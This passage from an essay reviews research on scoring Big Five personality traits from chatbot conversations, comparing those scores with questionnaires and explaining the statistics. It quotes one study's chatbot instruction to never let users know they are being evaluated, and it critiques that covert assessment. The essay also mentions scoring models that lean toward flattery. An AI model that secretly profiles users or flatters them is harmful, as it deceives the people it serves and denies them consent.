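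### Conversation as a supplement

The realistic accuracy model also gives a reason to keep both methods, because people and their observers have different information. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, point out that observers can't see a person's thoughts and feelings but can see facial expressions that the person can't. Self-reports may therefore be more accurate for openness and emotional stability, and observers' reports for extraversion.

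However, people flatter themselves more on traits where one end is clearly admirable. That favors observers for agreeableness, conscientiousness and the intellectual side of openness, and self-reports for extraversion. The two principles conflict on openness and extraversion, so the theory can't be used to decide which source to trust for every trait.

Psychologists studied this difference in job interviews long before chatbots existed. Ordinary interviews capture little of what personality questionnaires measure. Heimann and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found average correlations of .01 to .17 between the two. One remedy is the behavior description interview, introduced in 1982, in which candidates describe how they acted in past situations. But a 2014 review of 18 articles on personality and structured interviews found only one study with questions written specifically to measure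 personality traits. That study covered three facets and collected no data on job performance.

Heimann and colleagues extended the method to all of the Big Five. They wrote 60 possible questions about situations anyone with a job would have faced, and cut them to 15, three per trait, with the help of outside experts. They recruited 223 employees to act as applicants for a management trainee position. Pairs of trained psychology students asked the questions in 30 minutes, with no explanations or follow-ups, and rated each answer from 1 to 5 against examples of low, average and high behavior. The employees also filled in the IPIP-50, with "at work" added to every item.

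The interviewers' ratings correlated with the employees' self-ratings at .45 for extraversion, .41 for agreeableness, .39 for openness, .30 for conscientiousness and .18 for emotional stability. One would expect this pattern if strangers easily notice sociability but hardly notice worry. In Soto and John's data, by comparison, raters who knew the person agreed with the self-ratings at .63 for neuroticism.

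Correlations this low are a problem for anyone who wants one method to stand in for the other. For anyone who wants to combine them, they are an opportunity. If two scores each correlate *v* with an outcome and *r* with each other, their best weighted combination correlates

*v* √(2 / (1 + *r*))

with the outcome. Take two scores that each correlate .20 with job performance. If they correlate .90 with each other, using both raises the figure only to .21. If they correlate .35, it rises to .24. Disagreement is useful in this way only when both scores predict the outcome, since a random number would also disagree with the questionnaire.

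Heimann and colleagues checked this against ratings of 200 of the employees by their supervisors, who had not seen any of the scores. They matched each of three traits to the workplace behavior it should predict best. The last two columns of the table give the share of variance in the supervisors' ratings explained by the questionnaire and a test of verbal ability, first without the interview and then with it.

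| Trait | Supervisor's rating | Correlation, questionnaire | Correlation, interview | Variance explained without interview | Variance explained with interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Follows rules | .19 | .22 | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Agreeableness | Helps colleagues | .20 | .23 | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| Openness | Takes initiative | .22 | .30 | 6.2% | 10.9% |

The interview added a little in every case. Heimann and colleagues explain this with a model that divides personality judgments into what all observers agree on (the trait), what only the person believes (identity) and what only others believe (reputation). An interviewer's rating mixes the candidate's account with an outsider's view of it, so it may come closer to the trait than the candidate's opinion alone.

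The results don't fit the supplement view perfectly, though. The questionnaire no longer added a significant amount once the interview ratings were in the analysis, as supporters of replacement would hope. But it still had small positive weights (.10 to .14, compared with .18 to .23 for the interview), and 200 people are too few to distinguish a small contribution from none. The interview also required two trained people per candidate. A chatbot would remove most of the need for them, provided its scores are as good as theirs.

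### Not yet a measure in its own right

Skeptics raise several objections. Dukanovic and Krpan object that language models are often black boxes and can give varying outputs, which conflicts with the rigor psychologists expect of a test. The hardest objection to answer is circularity.

Supporters of conversation argue that self-reports are biased. Yet researchers train many systems to predict self-reports, which *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* calls the "so-called 'ground truth'", and then check the results against self-reports too. Suppose that questionnaire scores correlate .70 with the true trait. A conversation score that measured the trait perfectly would also correlate .70 with the questionnaire. To correlate more highly, it would have to reproduce some of the questionnaire's errors, and training on questionnaire scores rewards this. Because nobody knows how closely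 the questionnaire tracks the true trait, a conversation score that correlates .50 with it could be a poor copy of the questionnaire or a fairly good measure of the trait.

One response is to train on other people's judgments, as Liu did. Hickman and colleagues also compared this with training on self-reports, using three sets of recorded mock interviews with 1,073 people in total. The models trained on self-reports showed little evidence of reliability or validity. Those trained on ratings by people who watched the videos did better. Their reliability was mixed, but they agreed consistently with such ratings in new samples with different interview questions, and they predicted academic outcomes. Koutsoumpis and colleagues likewise explained, on average, 32% of the variance in observers' reports and only 12% in self-reports.

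Observers are an easier target partly because they and the model work from the same behavior, but a model trained on brief impressions could also learn observers' stereotypes. In a study by Funder and Melinda Blackman, judges watched between 5 and 30 minutes of video of a person. Longer viewing hardly changed how well the judges agreed with one another (.24 at 5 minutes and .26 at 30), but their agreement with the person's self-description rose from .21 to .27. Funder attributes the agreement between first impressions to shared stereotypes. Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that their algorithm often amplified gender differences in favor of women. In its *Research brief of Hickman et al.'s 2022 automated video interview personality assessments*, SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, advises organizations to proceed cautiously.

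Checking personality judgments against outside outcomes is a better way to avoid this circularity. Funder would trust a judgment of conscientiousness more if the person then arrived on time for nearly every class over three semesters. Fan's team did this kind of check by comparing chatbot scores with grades from the university registrar and ratings by the students' friends.

A score can predict an outcome without measuring the right trait. People who write well tend to get better grades, so a chatbot's conscientiousness score could predict grades because it reflects verbal ability. Heimann and colleagues guarded against this by measuring verbal ability and choosing a separate outcome for each trait. Even so, their interviewers' ratings of agreeableness correlated .23 with taking initiative, as strongly as with helping colleagues.

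Opacity is harder to fix, because the case for replacement partly depends on it. Fan considers it an advantage that applicants can't tell which features count. Dukanovic and Krpan point out that when a program finds its own features in the data, researchers also struggle to say beforehand which ones should indicate a trait. With a questionnaire, anyone can read an item like "Shirk my duties" and argue about whether it belongs on a conscientiousness scale. A prompted language model is easier to inspect than a program that finds its own features, since its instructions are in plain words and it can give reasons for each score. But the model generates those reasons too, and they may not reflect how it arrived at the score.

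The remaining complaint is that people receive different questions. If a chatbot presses one applicant for an example but not another, part of the difference between their scores may come from the chatbot. Designers can standardize the interview by giving everyone the same opening questions and a fixed follow-up whenever an answer lacks a specific event. The rules that Matšenas and colleagues wrote for each question partly do this. Questionnaires aren't perfectly uniform either, since people can have different occasions in mind when they rate the same item.

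Standardizing everything could also remove what makes conversation worthwhile. The W. W. Norton chapter cites research in which free-flowing job interviews were more valid for judging personality than rigidly scripted ones. Heimann and colleagues succeeded without any follow-up questions, which shows that a script can work, but they didn't test whether follow-ups would have worked better.

### Where the views part

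Evidence on four questions could decide between these views:

- How closely do conversation scores agree with questionnaire scores? Replacement requires close agreement, or a good reason to think the questionnaire is wrong where they differ. A supplement can manage with much less.
- Does guided questioning improve the scores? Both theories imply that it should. If any text of the same length works as well, there is little reason to build an interviewer.
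- Are the scores repeatable, and do they keep the five traits apart? If not, the skeptics are right, however natural the conversation feels.
- Do the scores resist faking and predict outcomes? If a questionnaire adds nothing to prediction once the conversation score is known, replacement makes sense. If each adds something, employers and researchers should use both, and if only the questionnaire does, they can skip the chat.

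## How closely conversation scores agree with questionnaire scores

Matšenas and colleagues gave the same people both a chat assessment and a questionnaire. They report moderate correlations between the two for all five traits and conclude that the scores for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism were "statistically equivalent". The correlations are encouraging but very imprecise, and the test they used can't show equivalence.

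### Thirty-three people, two sets of scores

The researchers hoped to recruit 100 people through social media and university channels, but only 33 completed the whole study. Most were young, educated and comfortable with technology. They all had the 20 short chats before filling in the IPIP-50. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the published correlations and the number of participants.

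| Trait | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | p-value for the difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .58 | .30 to .77 | .036 |
| Openness | .46 | .14 to .69 | .485 |
| Neuroticism | .44 | .11 to .68 | .441 |
| Conscientiousness | .42 | .09 to .67 | .084 |
| Agreeableness | .38 | .04 to .64 | .002 |

A confidence interval gives the range of true correlations that are reasonably compatible with the data. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, its sampling error is lopsided, so statisticians first convert it to a quantity called Fisher's *z*:

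*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)).

For agreeableness, *r* = .38 gives *z* = .400, with a standard error of 1/√(*N* − 3), or .183 for 33 people. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives .042 and .758, which convert back to correlations of .04 and .64. The true agreement could therefore be almost zero, or higher than the .51 that Soto and John found between people's self-ratings and ratings by someone who knew them.

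The intervals overlap so much that the order of the traits means little. The results also don't show that scores from a live chat agree with questionnaires better than scores from what people have already written. Matšenas and colleagues compare their correlations favorably with the .29 to .33 that earlier studies found using Facebook posts, but every interval in the table includes .33.

Taken at face value, the correlations are lower than Soto and John's peer correlations for every trait except openness. That is a little disappointing, because the chatbot works from the person's own account and should agree with that person more easily than a peer who forms an independent opinion.

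The fixed order may also have affected the results. Someone who has just told a chatbot about a missed deadline may hesitate to rate "Am always prepared" as very accurate, which would raise agreement. But 20 conversations are tiring, and careless ratings afterwards would lower agreement. Giving half the participants the questionnaire first would have made it possible to check for these effects. Matšenas and colleagues list the order as a limitation.

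They also ran a cluster analysis, which groups the scores that resemble each other most. For four traits, the conversation score paired with the questionnaire score for the same trait. The conversation score for conscientiousness paired with extraversion instead. With 33 people this could be chance, but a moderate correlation with the right questionnaire scale doesn't guarantee a low one with the wrong scale.

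### What a correlation of .46 means for one person

Suppose a woman's conversation score for openness is one standard deviation above average. The best prediction of her questionnaire score is *r* times that distance, or .46 standard deviations above average. Actual scores scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of

√(1 − *r*²) = √(1 − .46²) ≈ .89.

Without the chat, the best guess of her questionnaire score would be the group average, with a spread of one standard deviation. The chat narrows that spread by only 11%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 95% of people with her conversation score have questionnaire scores between about 1.3 standard deviations below average and 2.2 above. Around 30% of them score below average on the questionnaire, even though the chatbot rated them clearly more open than most.

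This much disagreement is acceptable for a researcher comparing large groups, because individual errors tend to cancel out, but not for a career counselor advising one student. If the student took both tests, the counselor would often have to choose between two different descriptions.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

The claim of equivalence rests on the last column of the first table. Matšenas and colleagues used paired t-tests, which check whether the average conversation score differs from the average questionnaire score by more than chance would explain. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when its p-value is below .05. The differences were significant for agreeableness and extraversion but not for the other three traits.

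But a non-significant result can also mean that the study was too small to detect a difference. In a study of three people, almost any difference would be non-significant, so treating non-significance as evidence of equivalence would make equivalence easiest to show in the smallest studies. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that this mistake is common in psychology. He searched one journal for "no effect" and found 108 articles, nearly all of which based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Matšenas and colleagues concede in their limitations section that the result for conscientiousness may reflect low statistical power "rather than true equivalence", though their abstract lists that trait as equivalent.

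An equivalence test starts from the assumption that a difference is large enough to matter, then checks whether the data rule that out. Researchers must first decide on the smallest difference that would matter. Medicine has some natural thresholds. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with lower back pain who mark their pain on a 100-millimeter line. They report feeling slightly better, rather than the same, when their mark changes by 9 millimeters, so a treatment whose effect is reliably smaller than that is practically equivalent to no treatment. Nobody has established such a threshold for conversation scores. It could be the smallest gap between conversation and questionnaire scores that would change a hiring decision.

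The simplest version consists of two one-sided tests. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two averages and Δ is the smallest difference that matters, the test statistics are

*t*ₗ = (*M*₁ − *M*₂ + Δ) / SE and *t*ᵤ = (*M*₁ − *M*₂ − Δ) / SE,

where, for two scores from the same *N* people,

SE = √((SD₁² + SD₂² − 2*r* SD₁ SD₂) / *N*).

With 33 people and the usual 5% error rate, *t*ₗ has to be at least 1.69 and *t*ᵤ at most −1.69. Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

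The published p-values are enough for a rough version of this test. For conscientiousness, a p-value of .084 with 33 people implies an ordinary t-statistic of about 1.78. Dividing by √33 gives an average gap of 0.31, measured in standard deviations of the individual differences (each person's conversation score minus their questionnaire score). The same steps for the other two traits give these results:

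| Trait | Estimated gap | 90% confidence interval | Equivalent if Δ = 0.5? | Equivalent if Δ = 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.02 to 0.61 | No | No |
| Neuroticism | 0.14 | −0.16 to 0.43 | Yes | No |
| Openness | 0.12 | −0.17 to 0.42 | Yes | No |

Conscientiousness fails with either threshold. The other two pass only if a gap of half a standard deviation is too small to matter. That is a generous standard, because at these correlations such a gap would move an average person to about the 70th percentile. Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the data, or they can pick one that gives the answer they want. By Lakens's figures, a study would need about 96 people for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 0.3, and about 215 for 0.2, even if the true difference were zero.

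### Equal averages and equal rankings

Even if the average scores passed a proper equivalence test, the chatbot could still describe individuals incorrectly. If three people score 40, 50 and 60 on a questionnaire and 60, 50 and 40 in a chat, the averages are identical but the ranking is reversed.

The results of Matšenas and colleagues show that correlation and agreement in averages are separate. Extraversion had the highest correlation but a significant difference in averages, while neuroticism had a lower correlation and no significant difference. The hybrid chatbot in *LLM-Based Interview Bot for Student Big Five Assessment and Career Recommendation* is an even clearer example. Its language model rates each free-text answer from 1 to 5, and 40 students took both this test and the ordinary IPIP-50.

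| Trait | Correlation | Difference in averages (0–100 scale) | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .71 | +7.3 | .006 |
| Openness | .66 | +7.4 | .002 |
| Conscientiousness | .56 | −1.4 | .428 |
| Neuroticism | .48 | +3.1 | .270 |
| Agreeableness | .31 | +4.7 | .054 |

Openness and extraversion, the two traits with the largest gaps in average scores, are also the two on which the chatbot ranked students best. The paper's abstract confuses these results. It describes openness and extraversion as the traits with "statistically significant relationships", but the p-values show a significant difference between the averages. With 40 students, the correlations for conscientiousness and neuroticism are also clearly significant.

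A wrong average is much easier to fix than a wrong ranking, because designers can recalibrate the scores. They need better information about each person to correct a ranking.

### How random error hides agreement

There is also a reason to think that .46 undersells the method, since random error lowers correlations. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2).

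Suppose that conversation and questionnaire scores would correlate .70 if neither contained random error. If the questionnaire has a reliability of .85 and the conversation .70, the observed correlation will be

.70 × √(.85 × .70) ≈ .70 × .77 ≈ .54.

Under these conditions, two measures of the same trait would have an observed correlation of only .77 even if their true correlation were 1.

Correcting the openness correlation of .46 for measurement error raises it to .60. But this correction uses an assumed reliability for the conversation scores, because nobody has measured it for this system. The corrected correlation would be .71 if that reliability were .50, and .53 if it were .90. The correction also widens the confidence interval around the correlation.

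The corrected figure estimates what a longer or repeated conversation might achieve. It doesn't apply to a person who has taken the test once, because their score still contains the error. The formula also corrects only for random error, not for distortions that both scores share, such as self-flattery.

### Why people find their scores accurate

Participants also rated how accurate their scores were, and both methods averaged about 4 out of 5 for every trait. When participants compared the methods overall, their average answer was "Both were equally accurate", though individual answers covered the full range. Matšenas and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that people accept conversational assessment, but it is much weaker evidence that the scores are right.

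One reason is that the two agreeableness scores correlate at .38 in the study's own data, so a person's two scores typically differ by almost a full standard deviation once both are on the same scale. They can't both be very accurate descriptions of the same person, yet both got a 4 for accuracy. People who rated one method as accurate also tended to rate the other that way, which suggests that some participants are generous raters. Ratings for the chat did vary more, especially for conscientiousness and extraversion, so some people may have found their chat scores quite wrong even though the average ratings were similar.

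People readily accept descriptions of themselves. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave a personality test to the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. A week later, he handed each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were otherwise identical, and most of their 13 statements came from an astrology book sold at a newsstand. All but one of the students marked the statement "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" as true.

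On a scale from 0 to 5, the students gave the sketch an average of 4.3 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. On average, they accepted 10 of its 13 statements. All but one rated the test itself 4 or 5, and these ratings were not significantly related to how many statements a student accepted. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the test a 4.

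The effect also occurs when an algorithm supposedly wrote the description. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (Agudo and Matute, 2021), participants answered dummy personality questions and all received the same vague report. They rated the algorithm's accuracy at 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9, or about 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is nearly the same as the ratings for the real scores in the chatbot study.

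Flattery also raises accuracy ratings. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) showed 238 people made-up predictions about their investing behavior, supposedly based on AI, astrology or a personality test. Participants rated the AI predictions about as valid as the personality-based ones and more valid than the astrological ones. People who received positive predictions rated them 1.2 points more valid, on a seven-point scale, than people who received negative predictions rated theirs. A scoring model that leans toward flattering scores, as the models in the Prisoner's Dilemma study did, could therefore get high accuracy ratings because of its bias.

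This comparison makes the chatbot's profiles look a little worse than they are, because a low extraversion score is more specific than anything in Forer's sketch, and an outgoing person could easily reject it. But many scores fall near the middle, where almost anyone can find something to agree with. A better test would show each participant their own profile and a stranger's, without labels, and ask which fits better. If people can't pick out their own, a rating of 4 out of 5 means very little. Like the questionnaire, this test would still be limited by how well people know themselves.

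### Real interviews with 518 people

Much larger studies have produced much lower correlations. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), human interviewers asked 555 American adults the same five questions about recent experiences that the group had used in its smaller study of 102 people. The participants came from research on how people adjust to stressful events, such as health problems or pressure at work. They spoke for about 15 minutes, producing transcripts that averaged almost 3,000 words, and filled in the BFI-10 in the same session. The analysis covers the 518 people with complete questionnaire scores.

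Three language models read the transcripts: GPT-4.1 Mini, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, and a DeepSeek model of the same size. Their scores correlated only weakly with the questionnaire scores. The highest correlation for any trait was .25, for conscientiousness, and no other trait exceeded .15 with any model. Among the ten questionnaire items, the highest correlation was .27, for "tends to be lazy".

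The models' errors were typically more than one point on the five-point scale for every trait except openness. The DeepSeek model had the smallest errors of the three on several items, even though its correlations were often close to zero.

Zhu, Jin and Coifman also sorted the scores into low, moderate and high. In most conditions, over 70% of the models' answers were within one category of the questionnaire result. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a program that called everyone moderate would get 100%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, stayed below .10.

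Inconsistent scoring doesn't explain these results. When GPT-4o Mini scored 50 of the participants three times, the reliability of its trait scores ranged from .81 to 1.00. This shows only that the model scores the same transcript consistently. A second interview with the same person might have led to different scores.

Asking the model to reason step by step before scoring made little difference, but the study tested this poorly because the prompt meant to omit reasoning also contained step-by-step instructions. In a follow-up on the same interviews, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that asked only for scores and got almost the same result. They also trained other models on the interviews and questionnaire scores. The table shows the correlations from the follow-up beside those from the 33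 chatbot users.

| Trait | GPT-4.1 Mini, scores only | GPT-4.1 Mini, with reasoning | Best trained model | Matšenas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .04 | .01 | .20 | .58 |
| Openness | .02 | .05 | .26 | .46 |
| Neuroticism | .07 | −.01 | .24 | .44 |
| Conscientiousness | .25 | .24 | .22 | .42 |
| Agreeableness | .13 | .13 | .17 | .38 |

The column for trained models overstates how well they perform, because it reports the best of eight versions for each trait. Changing a single training setting moved the correlation for conscientiousness from .22 to −.10, so some of the differences between versions are probably noise.

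### Why the results differ

Some of the gap between the last column and the others may be due to chance. One study had only 33 people, so the results for conscientiousness and agreeableness are compatible with the same true correlation in both studies. But chance is unlikely to explain the gaps for extraversion (.58 against .04) or openness (.46 against .02), and somewhat unlikely to explain the gap for neuroticism.

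The most obvious difference is that the interviewers, as in the smaller study, didn't aim their questions at particular traits, whereas the chatbot did. A firefighter in the sample, asked about an unpleasant event, described a serious fire from his early months as a lieutenant. His story is mostly about his job and contains very little evidence of how extraverted he is. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues also suggest that extraversion is hard to see when one person does nearly all the talking.

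This explanation fits neuroticism less well, because three of the five questions were about difficulties and coping. Perhaps calm and anxious people both sound distressed when they describe the worst thing that happened to them recently, so their answers may reflect the event more than the person. Asking about an ordinary annoyance, as the chatbot did, might better distinguish calm people from anxious ones.

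The questionnaires also differ in length, and a short one can make a moderate correlation look weak. The BFI-10 has two items per trait, and the IPIP-50 has ten. Two items that correlate at .27, the average for the IPIP-50's conscientiousness scale, have an alpha of only .43. If the BFI-10 has that reliability and the scoring model has a reliability of .95, the attenuation formula raises the correlation for conscientiousness from .25 to .39. The true correction is likely to be smaller, because alpha probably understates the reliability of two items chosen to cover different parts of a trait. The correction would raise the correlation for extraversion from .04 to no more than .06, so the BFI-10's length can't explain why that correlation is close to zero.

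Overlap between the chat and the questionnaire, by contrast, raises the correlations. The questions in the hybrid student chatbot and ChatFive were both based on the IPIP items, and the results were then compared with those same items. These two studies had the highest correlations, .71 and .77, but only 40 and 20 participants. Heimann's interviews probably best show how well targeted questions work in a larger sample. Their correlations with the IPIP-50 averaged .35, which is lower than the average of .46 that Matšenas and colleagues found.

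Newer models than the ones used in these studies might extract more from the same interviews. But training models on the interviews didn't raise any correlation above .26 either. Several hundred transcripts may be too few to train on, or fifteen minutes of talk about recent events may not contain much evidence of how outgoing or imaginative someone is. Longer transcripts didn't clearly help, since the correlations were higher when Zhu, Jin and Coifman used only the first 1,000 words of each interview than when they used the full text.

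## Whether guided questioning improves the scores

The correlations from the interviews that Zhu, Jin and Coifman analyzed may have been weak because the questions weren't aimed at personality, but those studies had no targeted interviews for comparison. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) tested this more directly in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*. They gave one chatbot three different instructions and randomly assigned people to them.

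### One chatbot, three instructions

In February 2024, Peters and colleagues recruited 600 Americans online, and 566 remained in the final sample. Each person sent 15 messages to a chatbot based on GPT-4, then rated the experience and filled in the 60-item BFI-2. One version of the chatbot had instructions to rate the user's Big Five traits through natural conversation, and another to get to know the user as if they had just met. A third had only the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", a common default. The researchers asked roughly half of the people using each version to chat as they would with a new acquaintance. The others could use the chatbot however they liked, for example to get help with a task.

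GPT-4 then rated every transcript three times on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The table shows how these conversation scores correlated with the BFI-2 scores, averaged over the two groups of users.

| Trait | Told to assess traits | Told to get acquainted | Told to be a helpful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .41 | .24 | .11 |
| Conscientiousness | .35 | .15 | .03 |
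| Extraversion | .54 | .19 | .09 |
| Agreeableness | .36 | .27 | .20 |
| Neuroticism | .55 | .24 | .16 |
| Average | .443 | .218 | .117 |

Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, and the same model scored everyone against the same questionnaire, so the differences very probably come from the conversations. With about 190 people per chatbot, the advantage of the assessing version over the getting-acquainted version is clear for extraversion and neuroticism, borderline for openness and conscientiousness, and possibly due to chance for agreeableness. The assessing version did as well with people free to use it as they liked (.45 on average) as with those told to chat (.44), presumably because it steered both groups into talking about themselves.

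The average of .443 is close to what Matšenas and colleagues found with 33 people, which makes their result more believable. It also supports telling a chatbot which traits to assess.

The experiment doesn't show that follow-up questions help, however, because all three versions could respond to what the person had just written. The getting-acquainted version was also instructed to keep the conversation going and collect useful information, and users rated its questions about as highly as the assessing version's. But its correlations were only half as large, so a lively, adaptive conversation is evidently not enough to match the assessing version's results.

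This early result came from a chatbot running on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and a scoring prompt that neither described the traits nor asked for evidence. Peters and colleagues regard their correlations as a lower bound. That is reasonable for the assessing version, but even a better scoring model would find little evidence of neuroticism in ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe.

GPT-4 also scored people too low on every trait, by amounts ranging from 0.4 points for openness to 1.6 for neuroticism. One likely reason is that it gave low scores when a transcript contained no sign of a trait. The scoring prompt that Matšenas and colleagues used also makes it easy to confuse missing evidence with a low score.

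### What users noticed, and who was misjudged

Peters and colleagues also tested whether probing for traits spoils the conversation. Users rated six aspects of the conversation from 1 to 7, including how natural and pleasant it was. The helpful assistant scored lowest on everything except the quality of its answers. The researchers found no systematic pattern of significant differences between the other two versions, and concluded that users considered them equally natural, pleasant, engaging and humanlike.

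This again treats a non-significant difference as no difference. Among people told to chat, the assessing version had the lower average on all six questions, by 0.24 to 0.47 points. Probing for traits may therefore make a conversation slightly less enjoyable, though the average pleasantness rating was still high, at 5.9 out of 7.

The researchers then checked whether the correlations differed by gender, age, race, education or income, which made 25 comparisons across the five traits. Only two showed a significant difference, both involving income. For example, the correlation for conscientiousness was .24 among people earning less than $50,000 and .06 among those earning more. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25 comparisons, so this is weak evidence of a problem.

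Errors in the level of the scores are more worrying. These errors differed significantly in seven of the 25 comparisons. GPT-4 underestimated conscientiousness by 1.18 points in the older half of the sample and by 0.87 points in the younger half. An employer who ranked applicants by such scores would put older people about 0.3 points behind younger people who had given the same answers on the questionnaire. Peters and colleagues describe the scores as relatively unbiased overall, but they call the analysis preliminary. They also pooled the transcripts from all three chatbots, so about two thirds came from conversations that weren't designed to assess personality.

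### Assessment without telling people

The participants gave informed consent and knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers told them nothing about the purpose of the study. The assessing chatbot's instructions included "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them".

A university ethics board approved this, and the participants were volunteers in a study who filled in a personality questionnaire a few minutes later. But a company could put the same sentence in its customer service chatbot's instructions, and someone who agrees to chat about a refund has not agreed to a personality assessment. They can't refuse the assessment or correct a wrong result if they don't know about it. The user ratings suggest that most people wouldn't notice, since the assessing chatbot seemed nearly as natural as the one meant only to get acquainted.

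Peters and colleagues warn that companies and political campaigns could use such inferences to target people. They recommend rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI and disclose what they have inferred. Identification alone would not solve the problem, because the participants in this study already knew the chatbot was an AI.

The one scientific advantage of secrecy is that people can't adjust their answers to an assessment they don't know about. But secrecy may not be needed to get scores of this quality. Matšenas and colleagues told participants the study's purpose in an ethics statement and found about the same correlations. Their participants had nothing to gain from looking good, though, so this doesn't show what would happen in a job application.

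Ordinary chatbot use also reveals a little about personality, even when nobody designed the chatbot to measure it. A correlation of .12 is almost useless for judging one person, but it could still be slightly better than guessing for an advertiser dividing millions of users into groups.

### Facebook posts and essays

Matšenas and colleagues suggest that guided conversation is why their correlations are higher than those from text people had already written. One study they cite, *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024), had two models rate 1,000 Facebook users from their latest 200 status updates, about 3,400 words per person. GPT-4's ratings correlated on average at .31 with scores from a 100-item IPIP questionnaire. The ratings reached much of that accuracy with just 20 updates.

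For 68 of these users, a Facebook friend had also filled in a short questionnaire about them. The friends' ratings correlated .30 on average with the users' own, so GPT-4 agreed with the users about as well as their friends did. These friends are a low standard for comparison, since the peers in Soto and John's study did considerably better.

*On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (Piastra and Catellani, 2025) tested GPT-4o on essays by 2,347 psychology students, who had written down whatever came to mind for 20 minutes. The model's personality scores correlated between .24 and .29 with the students' questionnaire scores. For tweets from 294 other people, the correlations ranged from about zero for openness to .28 for neuroticism.

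The model also gave a confidence rating for each score. On the tweets, these ratings were highest for extraversion and openness, the two traits it scored least accurately. A chatbot that used such ratings to decide when to stop asking questions would have the same problem as ChatFive.

Dialogue may not explain why the correlation is .44 rather than about .3, because these studies differ in almost everything else too, including the scoring model, the amount of text, whether people were writing for friends, a researcher or a chatbot, and which questionnaire they took. According to *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021), scores for the same trait from different Big Five questionnaires usually correlate between .6 and .9. Even Piastra and Catellani's students didn't all take the same questionnaire, because it changed over the years in which researchers collected the essays.

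The participants matter as well. A correlation is lower in a group of similar people, even if the method is equally accurate for each of them. If a method has a correlation of *r* in one group, and questionnaire scores in another group are only *u* times as spread out, the expected correlation in the second group is

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

With *r* = .44 and *u* = .7, this gives .32. A chatbot that performed like the assessing version could therefore look no better than the Facebook study if its users varied 30% less.

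The comparison across studies could also be used to argue that dialogue makes scores worse. The getting-acquainted chatbot held live conversations and reached only .22, less than GPT-4 achieved with old Facebook posts. A more sensible conclusion is that the content of the text matters more than whether it came from a live conversation.

### Personality from questions about jobs

Li (2026), in *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance*, a thesis at Auburn University, found that chatbot questions about something other than personality did not produce worse scores. Li took chatbot transcripts from 133 people who had answered questions about their vocational interests (the kinds of work they would like to do). The same people filled in questionnaires on personality, intellect and emotional intelligence. Li had language models and previously trained prediction models score all of these from the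 transcripts.

Personality scores from the vocational answers agreed with the questionnaires about as well as scores from questions written to assess personality, and separated the traits about as well. In some cases they did better. The exception was emotional intelligence, which the trained models couldn't infer as well from the vocational answers. Language models inferred it better than the trained models did, and also separated the traits better overall.

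With only 133 people, "about as well" is an imprecise finding. An observed correlation of .40 would have a 95% confidence interval from .25 to .53, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage for targeted questions. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people show evidence of a trait only when asked about it. It also suggests that one general conversation could provide scores for several traits, without the 20 separate questions that Matšenas and colleagues wrote.

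Self-disclosure, how much people reveal about themselves, may explain both Li's result and the experiment with three chatbots, though neither study tested this. Even a question that isn't about personality, such as what work someone would enjoy, can get people to talk about themselves. Someone might say that they could never work in sales because they dread calling strangers, and that they like to finish one task before starting another. Those answers are useful evidence of low extraversion and high conscientiousness. Someone who asks a helpful assistant to rewrite an email may not reveal anything similar about themselves.

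*How do we get to know someone?* (Brockbank, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that guided questioning improves the scores. In the study, 188 people each answered three personal questions and three small-talk questions in writing, with no chatbot and no follow-ups. GPT-4o then predicted how the same people had rated themselves on 60 scales, 44 of them from a Big Five questionnaire. Its predictions were more accurate when based on the personal answers than on the small talk. The personal answers were also about 16% longer, even though every question had a two-minute minimum, so length may account for some of the difference.

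The amount of disclosure can't be the whole explanation, because the people in Zhu, Jin and Coifman's interviews talked at length about difficult events in their lives and their scores still had little relation to their questionnaire results. It may matter whether people reveal their usual preferences and reactions or describe one unusual event. Vocational questions ask about preferences directly. This explanation would also fit the older finding in the W. W. Norton chapter that interviews about thoughts and feelings led to better judgments than interviews about daily activities.

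A statement like "I dread calling strangers" is close to a questionnaire item and draws on the same self-image, so questions that invite such statements could raise agreement with the questionnaire without measuring the trait any better. Questions about specific events might lower agreement while adding information that the questionnaire lacks.

### Two hours about a person's life

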